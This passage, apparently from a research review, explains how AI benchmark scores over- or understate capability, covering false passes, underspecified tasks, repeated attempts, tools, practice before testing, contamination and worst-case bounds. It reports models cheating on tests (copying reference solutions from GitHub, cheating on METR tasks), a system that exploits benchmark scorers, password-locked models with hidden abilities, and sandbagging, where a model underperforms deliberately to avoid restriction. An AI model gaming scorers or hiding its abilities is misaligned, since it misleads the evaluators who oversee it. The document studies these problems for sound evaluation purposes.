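Take a reported rate of 40% and the shares from Dong and colleagues' audit, f = 16/150 and b = 7/150:

(0.400 + 0.064) / (1 − 0.028) = 0.464 / 0.972 ≈ 47.7%

The rounded shares of 10.7% and 4.7% give a result of 47.8%. If all the passes were genuine, the score was nearly eight points too low. The audit's 95% interval gives a range of about 45% to 51%, assuming the same ratio of false failures to broken tasks.

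The shares f and b have to come from the same benchmark and a similar agent, because they change as agents improve. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. If a weak agent solves 30 of the other 90, broken tasks account for 10 of its 70 failures, or 14%. If a strong agent solves 88 of them, broken tasks account for 10 of its 12 failures, or 83%.

Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised the scores of strong agents more than those of weak ones. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, fixed them and ran 19 agents on both versions. Based on a linear fit to the results, an agent that scored 60% on the original would gain about 4.5 points. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gained more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents still couldn't solve them.

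False passes inflate the score. If a share p of the recorded passes is false, the first term in the numerator becomes S(1 − p). In the example above, the two kinds of error would cancel out if about 19% of the passes were false. False passes can be that common. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked its access to GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Dong and colleagues checked no recorded passes, so their audit can't show whether the five benchmarks have a similar problem.

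### What missing details cost

Tasks that audits find to be missing information may also be harder in other ways. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removed information from 48 tasks that had complete instructions. Each task was given six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version, including the complete one, three times in each of four agent programs (the software that gives a model its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

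In one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't specify what to do with it. The scorer checks for the number of lines in every version. To succeed, an agent must finish the intended work and follow all the rules of the complete version.

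| Version of the task | Finished the work | Followed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The same agents succeeded in three-quarters of the complete tasks but at most a third of the incomplete ones. Since the work was the same, a low score on an incomplete task is poor evidence that an agent can't do the work.

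The score of zero for missing rules needs careful interpretation. The complete version of one scheduling task forbids the agent from opening certain protected files. The version with missing rules drops the ban, removes the warnings from the descriptions of the tools that open those files, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The scorer still fails any agent that opens the files. Agents finished the work as often as with complete instructions, but nearly all of them broke a rule they could not have known.

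Agents that stopped to ask for the missing information got no reply, so asking usually led to a failure. To estimate how agents might have done with replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average success rate of the same model and agent program on the complete version of the task. This raised the estimated success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, from 19.4% to 29.1% with missing context, and from zero to 3.2% with missing rules. These estimates assume that a reply would supply everything the agent lacked and that the agent hadn't broken a rule before asking.

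### Incomplete requests in real work

One could object that failures on underspecified tasks reveal a real weakness in the agent rather than a flaw in the test. People rarely write complete instructions, and a good assistant works out what they meant or asks. On this view, an agent that succeeds only with perfect instructions is less capable, and correcting its score would hide that.

AM-Bench partly supports this view. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the two lowest averages over the incomplete versions. The ability to cope with gaps is therefore partly separate from the ability to do the work, and a customer with vague requests should care about both. In three of the four agent programs, agents asked questions in only about one run in ten on average. Even with the estimated benefit of replies, the success rate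 with a missing goal would be less than half the rate with complete instructions.

But a test of this ability has to give the agent some way to succeed other than by luck. It could let the agent ask questions, hide the answer somewhere in the files or accept any reasonable interpretation. The Windows 3.11 task does none of these, and even a brilliant engineer would probably fail it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between minor and major gaps. An agent's failure is fair evidence of a weakness when the gap is minor, such as one that the project's history would resolve, but not when the agent had to guess an arbitrary file path.

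An auditor who expects agents to work out the usual meaning of a vague request will count fewer failures as false, which lowers f and the corrected rate. Two auditors could therefore report different corrected rates for the same runs without either making a mistake.

The better figure depends on how people will use the agent. For a company whose staff write short, vague requests and don't answer questions, 12.5% may be more realistic. Someone assessing whether an agent could help with a dangerous task should use the 76.5%, on the assumption that a determined user would supply the missing details.

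## Bringing out unused ability: attempts, tools and practice before the test

Even when a task is complete and the scorer is fair, a model can score far below its capability because the test procedure gives it little chance to show what it can do. An evaluator can allow more attempts, provide tools, or let the model practise first. All three usually raise the measured rate s_t, but part of the rise may come from lucky guesses, the tools themselves, or new learning.

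### Repeated attempts

An evaluator could measure pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, by making exactly k attempts at each task, but the result would be noisy. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, n, and work out how often a random selection of k of them would contain a success. If r of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

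pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and succeeds once. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. This counting method is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions. Treating the observed success rate of 25% as the true rate instead gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

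Extra attempts help most when a model succeeds occasionally on many tasks. A model that solves every task half the time will solve about 94% of them within four attempts (its pass@4), but one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 50%. Real models tend to be closer to the second case. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks. Their figures imply that a model's success rate on a question was on average only about eight percentage points from zero or 100%, whichever was closer.

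A correct answer among k attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. A programmer can run each candidate program against tests, but a chemist with ten predicted products may have to carry out the reaction to learn which one is right, and by then no longer needs the prediction.

Even a fairly good checker can waste most of the benefit. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. With 50 attempts, the model's pass@50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But the first answer that the checker accepts is correct only

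0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

of the time, and more attempts won't change that.

Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%. And extra attempts can't remove an obstacle that every attempt shares, such as having to write Brainfuck code without running it.

### Pooling 21 models

Fowler and colleagues wanted to know how much a benchmark understates what people could get from existing models if they chose well among models and answers. They compared the best single model on each benchmark with three idealised procedures:

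| Procedure | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 82.4% | |
| For each question, the model most likely to get it right | 88.8% | 54% |
| All 21 models once, keeping a correct answer if there is one | 91.7% | 66% |
| All 21 models ten times each, keeping a correct answer if there is one | 95.2% | 82% |

Choosing the best-scoring model for each question can overstate the achievable success rate. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and an evaluator runs each of them ten times. The best of them will get about eight out of ten by luck. Reporting 80% as the achievable rate would be wrong, because that model still has only a 50% chance of answering correctly on the next attempt.

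This error shrinks as the number of attempts per model grows, so Fowler and colleagues fitted a curve to the shrinkage and read off the value it approaches. In its simplest form the curve is

estimate from G attempts = α + β · G^(−λ)

where G is the number of attempts per model and α is the corrected value. This simple form needs about 50 attempts to fit well, so with only ten they used a more flexible curve and compared the results with a separate statistical model. The correction was small on average, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but larger on the programming test BigCodeBench, where it lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%.

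The 82% in the study's full title, which says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, is the average reduction in errors across the 16 benchmarks. The reduction is 73% when calculated from the average accuracies, with errors falling from 17.6% to 4.8%. Running every model ten times cost about 55 times as much as the best single model, according to the detailed results, although the abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost.

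The procedures that keep any correct answer assume a perfect and free judge, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, accuracy rose from 94% to 100% when all 21 models answered once. Twenty-one random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time, so the perfect score means little. Guessing can't explain the gains on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents have to complete work on a computer. Combining one run of each model raised the share of tasks solved from the best model's 40.8% to 57.4%, and combining ten runs of each raised it to 74.2%.

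These results are for a pool of models, so they don't give the capability c_t of any one of them. But they matter to someone who can use several models and check their work, which could include an attacker who can test whether a program breaks into a computer.

### Chemistry software

Chemists use software to calculate reaction energies and plan syntheses, so a test without tools can be a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a laboratory. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, such as designing a molecule to fit given constraints or identifying a compound from its spectra. The models could call 75 chemistry tools, plus general tools for running Python and handling files. Each task had a limit of 10 to 100 calls. The researchers then repeated the test with tool calls disabled. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a few kinds of task allow partial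 credit.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.195 | 0.509 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.129 | 0.404 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.162 | 0.401 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.153 | 0.306 |

Tools at least doubled each of the 14 models' scores, but the size of the gain was hard to predict. MiMo-V2.6-Flash and GPT-oss-120b scored almost the same without tools but 12 points apart with them. Gemma-4-26B rose from last place to ninth when the models had tools.

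Some of the gain was certain in advance, because a model without tools cannot do 70 of the tasks. In 50 of them, an agent has to find good reaction conditions by choosing experiments and seeing their measured yields, and it scores zero if it reports conditions it hasn't tested. The other 20 require output files from a simulation. Judging by Qwen3.8-27B's scores on these 70 tasks, they account for about 0.027 of its 0.239 gain, so most of the improvement came from other tasks.

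Much of the rest depends on calculations that only the software can realistically do. For example, an answer about the energy of a reaction must be within one kilocalorie per mole of the reference value. The model still has to choose a suitable method and enter the right electric charge and spin state, and all 14 models made errors on simulation tasks even when every calculation ran to completion. The score with tools therefore measures chemistry knowledge and software skill together, which is the relevant combination for a laboratory that has the software.

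The scores with tools may also be too low. Each model worked alone in a simple loop, with no separate planner or review step, and some of the mistakes look avoidable. In one case a tool's output showed that a proposed structure had the wrong molecular formula, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still ranked that structure above one with the right formula. Seven of the design tasks were impossible, and the agents should have said so, but they submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a review step would catch such errors.

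### Practice before the test

Before a test, some models have seen far more tasks of the same kind than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training data prepares a model better for a multiple-choice test without leaking the test's answers.

They compared 56 base models, which are models that have had only pretraining, on the exam questions of MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training, they fitted the equation

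accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − e) + θN

where r is the accuracy of guessing, C the amount of computation in pretraining, e the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number θ is then the lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computation.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each test. Older models gained much more from the practice, and some of them had previously done no better than guessing.

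To check that exposure could produce such a lead, the researchers used only the older models. They gave one group the practice and left the other unchanged, then gave both groups the full practice.

| Lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
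| The same, after practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models' lead depended on the form of the question. They had no clear lead when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer, but they were well ahead when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorised answers would probably have helped with both forms, so this suggests that the newer models had mainly become better at the multiple-choice format.

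The remedy is train-before-test, which gives every model the same practice on a task type before measuring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's practice questions, and then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

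They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Its average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after practice. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before practice and about 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

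Much of these models' apparent specialisation therefore came from what they had practised. The result is partly selected, because the researchers dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Many benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models.

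### Practice with one labelled example

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a version of train-before-test that needs almost no practice data. It uses reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task many times and makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method has two steps:

- The model repeatedly attempts a single question with a known answer, and the training rewards correct attempts. This mainly teaches it the form of the task.
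- The model answers each test question 32 times without seeing the correct answer. The training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards it.

In one of their tests, a model has to name the diagnosis from a real hospital patient's history, examination findings and test results. Accuracy rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B, a small model. It rose from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B, a version trained on medical material.

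The method also narrowed the gaps between base models and versions that other researchers had trained to reason about maths. In published results, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared after every model had gone through the two steps. Versions trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so some of the earlier training had added more than familiarity.

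After practice, a small Llama model's score on 500 competition maths problems rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the score of its reasoning-trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 49 points to 6. But the scores before practice came from earlier papers, so differences in prompts and settings may explain part of the change.

Wang and Heckel tested whether training on the test questions, even without the answers, gives models an unfair advantage. They trained models on half of the maths problems and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

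The second step works only if the most common answer is usually right. Without the first step, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to make its answers match on the hospital cases by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The method also doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs rarely look alike, which makes voting between them uninformative.

### Revealing an ability or creating it

The main objection to practice before a test is that it may create the ability the test then measures. A model that does well after practising on six hundred thousand maths problems may have learned the maths from those problems, in which case its low score beforehand was accurate.

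Zhang and colleagues have a partial answer. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed closely with the rankings on the benchmarks after practice (average τ of 0.78), so most of the order was there before the practice. For models also trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. This evidence doesn't show how much the models learned from the practice, because every model could have learned a great deal without changing rank.

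The number of examples helps an evaluator judge how much a model could have learned from them. One hospital case with its diagnosis can show a model how to lay out an answer, but it can't teach medicine. The rest of Wang and Heckel's method supplies no correct answers. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 40% of its responses and spreads the rest over several wrong diagnoses, a vote among the responses picks the right one. Training then makes the model give that diagnosis more often. This changes the model, but it uses knowledge the model already had. If a method instead uses tens of thousands of labelled examples, an evaluator can't rule out that the model learned much of the skill during practice.

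The content of the examples matters as well as their number. A worked solution contains a method that a model could copy, while an answer given only as a letter from A to D contains very little information. In 2026, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues fine-tuned models on duplicates of some of a benchmark's questions, which raised accuracy by up to 22 points on other questions from the same benchmark. The improvement usually didn't carry over to related benchmarks. A large gain after practice, even on new questions, may therefore reflect familiarity with one test's style more than the broader skill the test is meant to measure.

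If the budget includes training, both kinds of gain count towards capability. The distinction matters when the budget excludes training, for example because the evaluator wants to know what ordinary users can do with a model through a website. It matters less for a model with downloadable parameters, because anyone with enough computing power can give it the same practice.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

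Evaluators usually can't tell whether their methods have brought out all of an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's accuracy with the password.

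They did this for programming, maths, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorise.

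When a model was password-locked on several subjects, training it on only one also recovered ability in all the others. The improvement was usually as large as with examples from every subject, though the results on MMLU varied. Training on one subject often worked even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When a weaker model wrote the examples, the locked model surpassed it but often stayed far below its own accuracy with the password, however many examples it received. This seriously limits tests of very advanced abilities, where nobody may be able to write a good demonstration. Even good demonstrations left a large gap on explaining errors in code.

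An evaluator without good demonstrations can train the model by rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked badly in maths because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

The experiments show that a little training can bring out a large ability that ordinary prompts miss. They probably make recovery look easier than it usually is, because the researchers added the lock to a finished model. When they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, recovery took two to four times as many examples. An unused ability that arose naturally might also have a more complicated cause than a missing password. The later results on hospital cases and maths come from models that nobody had locked, but the true ability of those models is unknown.

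A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because it has learned that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. The low score looks the same as one caused by a poor prompt or scarce training data, but better prompts and more attempts may not raise it.

### When training fails too

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why a model that still fails a task after fine-tuning may nevertheless be able to do it. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets until training levelled off, then tested them on the same examples. To make the scoring uniform, they turned each example into a multiple-choice question and asked it several times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right answer less than 20% of the time.

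On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned. The correct answers had been in the training data, so this wasn't a failure to extend a lesson to new cases. Xue and colleagues traced the failures to five causes:

- The model lacked background knowledge that the example took for granted.
- The example contradicted something the model had learned in pretraining.
- Two similar examples had contradictory answers.
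- Later examples overwrote what the model had learned from earlier ones.
- The training was too short for a rare or complicated pattern.

The remedy depended on why the model failed. When it lacked background knowledge, training for longer on the same examples barely helped. Training it on relevant background text and then repeating the fine-tuning raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9 to 14 points. In these cases, the original failure was a fair sign that the model lacked the knowledge, but it didn't show that the model couldn't learn it.

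The other causes have more to do with how the researchers ran the training. Keeping contradictory examples in separate batches raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.1% on one mixture of tasks. Continuing training for as long as it helped raised its accuracy from 88.2% to 90.1% on tasks it had learned poorly. These gains are modest, but the second concerns rare patterns in particular. An evaluator who uses a short, fixed course of practice to make up for scarce pretraining data can therefore run into the same problem if the practice set has only a few examples of the rare task type.

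## When a reported success rate is a lower bound, and when it is not

Scarce training data, missing inputs, faulty scorers and weak elicitation all tend to push a success rate below the model's capability. Other errors push it up, so a reported rate is a lower bound on capability only under some conditions.

### Four conditions and a proof

Let C = Σ w_t c_t be the model's capability over the whole test, which averages the capability c_t on each task type using that type's share w_t. The reported score S gives a lower bound on C if:

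- false passes are no more common than false failures,
- the stated budget allows the test procedure,
- the claim is about the same mix of task types as the test, and
- the evaluator allows for sampling error by using L, the lower end of a confidence interval, instead of S itself.

To prove this, let R be the share of tasks the model would solve in the long run under the test procedure. On each task type, the model's long-run success rate can't exceed c_t, the highest rate any allowed procedure can reach, because the test procedure is itself allowed. Averaging over the types gives R ≤ C.

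Next, let P be the share of all tasks that end in a false pass, and F the share that end in a false failure. In the long run the evaluator would see a score of

E[S] = R + P − F

so E[S] ≤ R whenever P is no larger than F. Finally, the lower end of a 95% interval lies above E[S] only about 2.5% of the time. Apart from that risk,

L ≤ E[S] ≤ R ≤ C

Broken tasks don't upset the argument, since they can only lower R.

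A reported success rate may not be a lower bound if any one of the conditions fails. For example, too many false passes can raise the score above the model's actual capability. A model that can't solve any of 100 tasks but finds the answer files for 40 of them scores 40% when it should score 0%.

A reported success rate is also not a lower bound for users who get fewer attempts than the evaluation allowed. If a model solves each task 30% of the time, its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A user who gets one attempt has only a 30% chance of success.

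A success rate measured on one mix of tasks may not be a lower bound for another mix. The earlier model solved 95% of common tasks and 20% of rare ones, so it scored 87.5% on a test with one rare task in ten. If no procedure would improve it, its capability on an even mix is 57.5%. An evaluator can correct for this by finding a lower bound for each task type and averaging the bounds, weighted by each type's share of the mix that the claim is about. The lower bound for a type that the test left out is zero.

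A reported success rate can be too high by chance. A model that solves half of all tasks has a 17% probability of solving at least seven out of ten. If it scores 70%, the lower end of the Wilson interval is about 40%, which is still below its true rate of 50%.

### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen the test questions can recite answers it could not work out. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The number of copies ranged from none to 3,162. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum.

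The researchers then altered the problems by changing either the wording or the numbers. Models that had trained on up to 316 copies scored at most 0.04% on the altered problems. They had memorized the text of the solutions without learning any mathematics that the test could detect.

Such memorised answers were fragile. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. After training on MATH's separate practice problems, lightly contaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse, apparently because the practice overwrote what they had memorised. Train-before-test may therefore lower some inflated scores as well as raise some that are too low.

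The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so the threshold of 100 copies may not hold for commercial models, which can both memorise and reason. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports clear signs of leaked tests in much larger models. The researchers gave four public base models a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their solutions, even copying a misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

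The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

The recalculation is harsh because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked question without the leak. But it is not quite a worst case, because it detects only the leaked questions that the model reproduced exactly. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that ERNIE is the worst of the four. If the detected leaks did not lower ERNIE's scores and no other leaks raised them, its average without the detected leaks would be between 68.55 and 85.17. The other three models' averages fall inside that range, both before and after the same adjustment.

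Small changes to familiar tasks can also expose inflated scores. On 89 programming tasks, two models lost 13 and 16 points when the requirements or starting code changed, though the new versions may also have been harder.

Contamination may not affect every test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 maths competition did better on its problems than their results on an older maths test would predict. They found no clear sign of this (p = 0.15) but couldn't rule out a modest effect.

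### Exploits, guesses and lucky runs

An agent can also pass a test by attacking the scorer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches agent benchmarks for ways to pass without doing the work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task. These results show that the scorers can be exploited, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents do so.

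Some models cheat in ordinary tests, and the result can then depend mostly on how the scorer treats cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, according to eWeek (2026). The higher figure means little because only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for a lower bound, but the estimate may be too low because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly.

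Lucky guesses are a subtler problem. Someone who guesses blindly on four-option questions will get 25% of new ones right too, so 25% is a fair lower bound on their success rate at such questions. It is not a lower bound on how often they could answer without seeing the options. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, then

S = k + (1 − k)/4

and a score of 40% means that k is only 20%. A model that can rule out one or two options guesses better than this, so k could be lower still.

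Selecting the best of several runs also inflates a score. If a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time and a developer publishes the best of 20 runs, the published score will be about 59% on average. A confidence interval does little to correct this, because the standard formula assumes a single run. One run has a 3% chance of producing a Wilson interval entirely above 50%, but the best of 20 runs has a 44% chance. The same problem arises when an evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the best one, unless the evaluator then tests that prompt on new tasks.

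### Errors that cancel

A single test can contain errors in both directions. The table shows three models that all score 60 on a test with 100 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it could solve within the budget | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Lost because the procedure lacked a useful tool | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Lost to false failures | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Gained from false passes | +5 | +15 | +25 |
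| Reported score | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The score is too low for A, exactly right for B and too high for C, and a reader who sees only the 60 can't tell which case applies. Model B also shows that the four conditions are stricter than they need to be. Its false passes outnumber its false failures, but the missing tool lowers its score by the same amount. The score is a lower bound whenever P − F is no larger than C − R, the loss caused by the procedure. An evaluator rarely knows C − R, though, so relying on this looser condition is risky.

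A scoring bug lowered scores on the MATH benchmark, while contamination raised them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program gave the benchmark's reference solutions only about 70%, because it removed a marker that it needed to read the answers. Under that program, a contaminated model that recited every solution would also have scored about 70%. An evaluator who knew about the bug but not the contamination would have corrected the score upwards, further from the model's true ability.

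Even one scorer can overstate some models and understate others. Suppose it passes 90% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work. A model that really solves 80% of the tasks will score

0.9 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 73%

while a model that really solves 5% will score

0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% ≈ 9%

With this scorer, false passes and false failures cancel out for a model that solves a third of the tasks. If a model solves fewer, its reported score is too high on average, because the scorer has more incorrect work to pass by mistake. False passes therefore inflate very low scores the most, and people are most inclined to read those scores as underestimates.

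An evaluator who has only a rough idea of the scorer's accuracy can still limit the damage. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which deals with language models as raters, uses ranges for the raters' accuracy to find a range for the true share. If the scorer passes a share a of correct work and a share b of incorrect work, rearranging the sums above gives

R = (S − b) / (a − b)

If the reported score is 60%, with a between 85% and 95% and b between zero and 10%, the real success rate is between about 59% and 71%, before allowing for sampling error. The reported score is probably too low, though it may not be.

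### Worst-case bounds for unscorable tasks

If a chemistry prompt leaves out the reagent, a wrong answer is almost no evidence of whether the model could have predicted the product from complete information. Economists face similar gaps when people don't answer a survey. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains how to handle these gaps with partial identification, which means finding the full range of values consistent with the data instead of forcing a single estimate.

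Counting every unscorable task as a failure gives a lower bound on the model's success rate with complete inputs, and counting every one as a success gives an upper bound. If a share g of all the test's tasks are scorable and solved by the model, and a share u are unscorable, that success rate lies between g and g + u. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, calls such limits worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing outcomes and so give the widest range consistent with the data.

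GPT-6 Astra's reported score on predicting chemical reactions was 63.0%. Reductions, oxidations and deprotections, the three classes whose prompts mostly lacked a reagent, make up 1,336 of the 5,000 test reactions. GPT-6 solved 3,024 of the others, so the bounds are

3,024 / 5,000 ≈ 60.5%

(3,024 + 1,336) / 5,000 = 87.2%

The same calculation for the other two leading models, again from the counts and percentages that Aneesh and colleagues published, gives:

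| Model | Reported | Three classes all failures | Three classes all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 60.5% | 87.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 53.4% | 80.1% |

GPT-6's reported score is near the bottom of its range because it solved only 126 of the reactions in the three classes. Opus 5's score is much higher in its range, but the two ranges are almost identical. Without further assumptions, the data can't show which model would do better if the prompts named the reagents.

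Narrowing GPT-6's range requires better data, because testing more reactions of the same kind would do little to narrow it. Sampling error adds only about one point at each end of the range, while the missing reagents account for nearly 27 points. As Manski notes, a larger sample also brings more missing data, so the uncertainty from missing data doesn't shrink.

The choice of what to set aside is rough. Setting aside all 1,439 prompts that read "No reagents", instead of the three classes, would widen the range slightly, to 28.8 points.

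### What it costs to narrow the range

Many readers will find 60.5% to 87.2% too vague to be useful. An evaluator can narrow it by assuming something about the reactions in the three classes:

| Assumption about GPT-6 with complete prompts | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% to 87.2% |
| It would still solve every reaction that it solved without the reagent | 63.0% to 87.2% |
| Its success rate on the three classes would lie between its lowest and highest rates on the other named classes | 76.9% to 85.1% |
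| Its success rate on the three classes would equal its rate on the rest of the test | 82.5% |

The assumption that GPT-6 would keep its existing successes is hard to dispute, but it narrows the range by only 2.5 points. Using the rates on other classes as bounds narrows it far more, to between 61.4% (reactions that swap one functional group for another) and 92.3% (acylations). But the test doesn't rule out that reductions are harder or easier than all of these classes.

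To get a single figure, the evaluator has to assume that the reagents are missing at random, so that the affected reactions are no harder or easier for the model than the rest. Researchers often make this assumption about missing data, but it fits poorly here because the gaps are concentrated in particular kinds of chemistry. Manski calls the general trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

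A second source of data can sometimes narrow the range of possible success rates. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' records give ranges of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100% for their patients' chance of survival. If the three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could combine several incomplete tests of one model in this way, but would have to assume that the tests measure the same success rate. That assumption might fail if one of them uses harder reactions.

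### Why the upper end of an interval is not a ceiling

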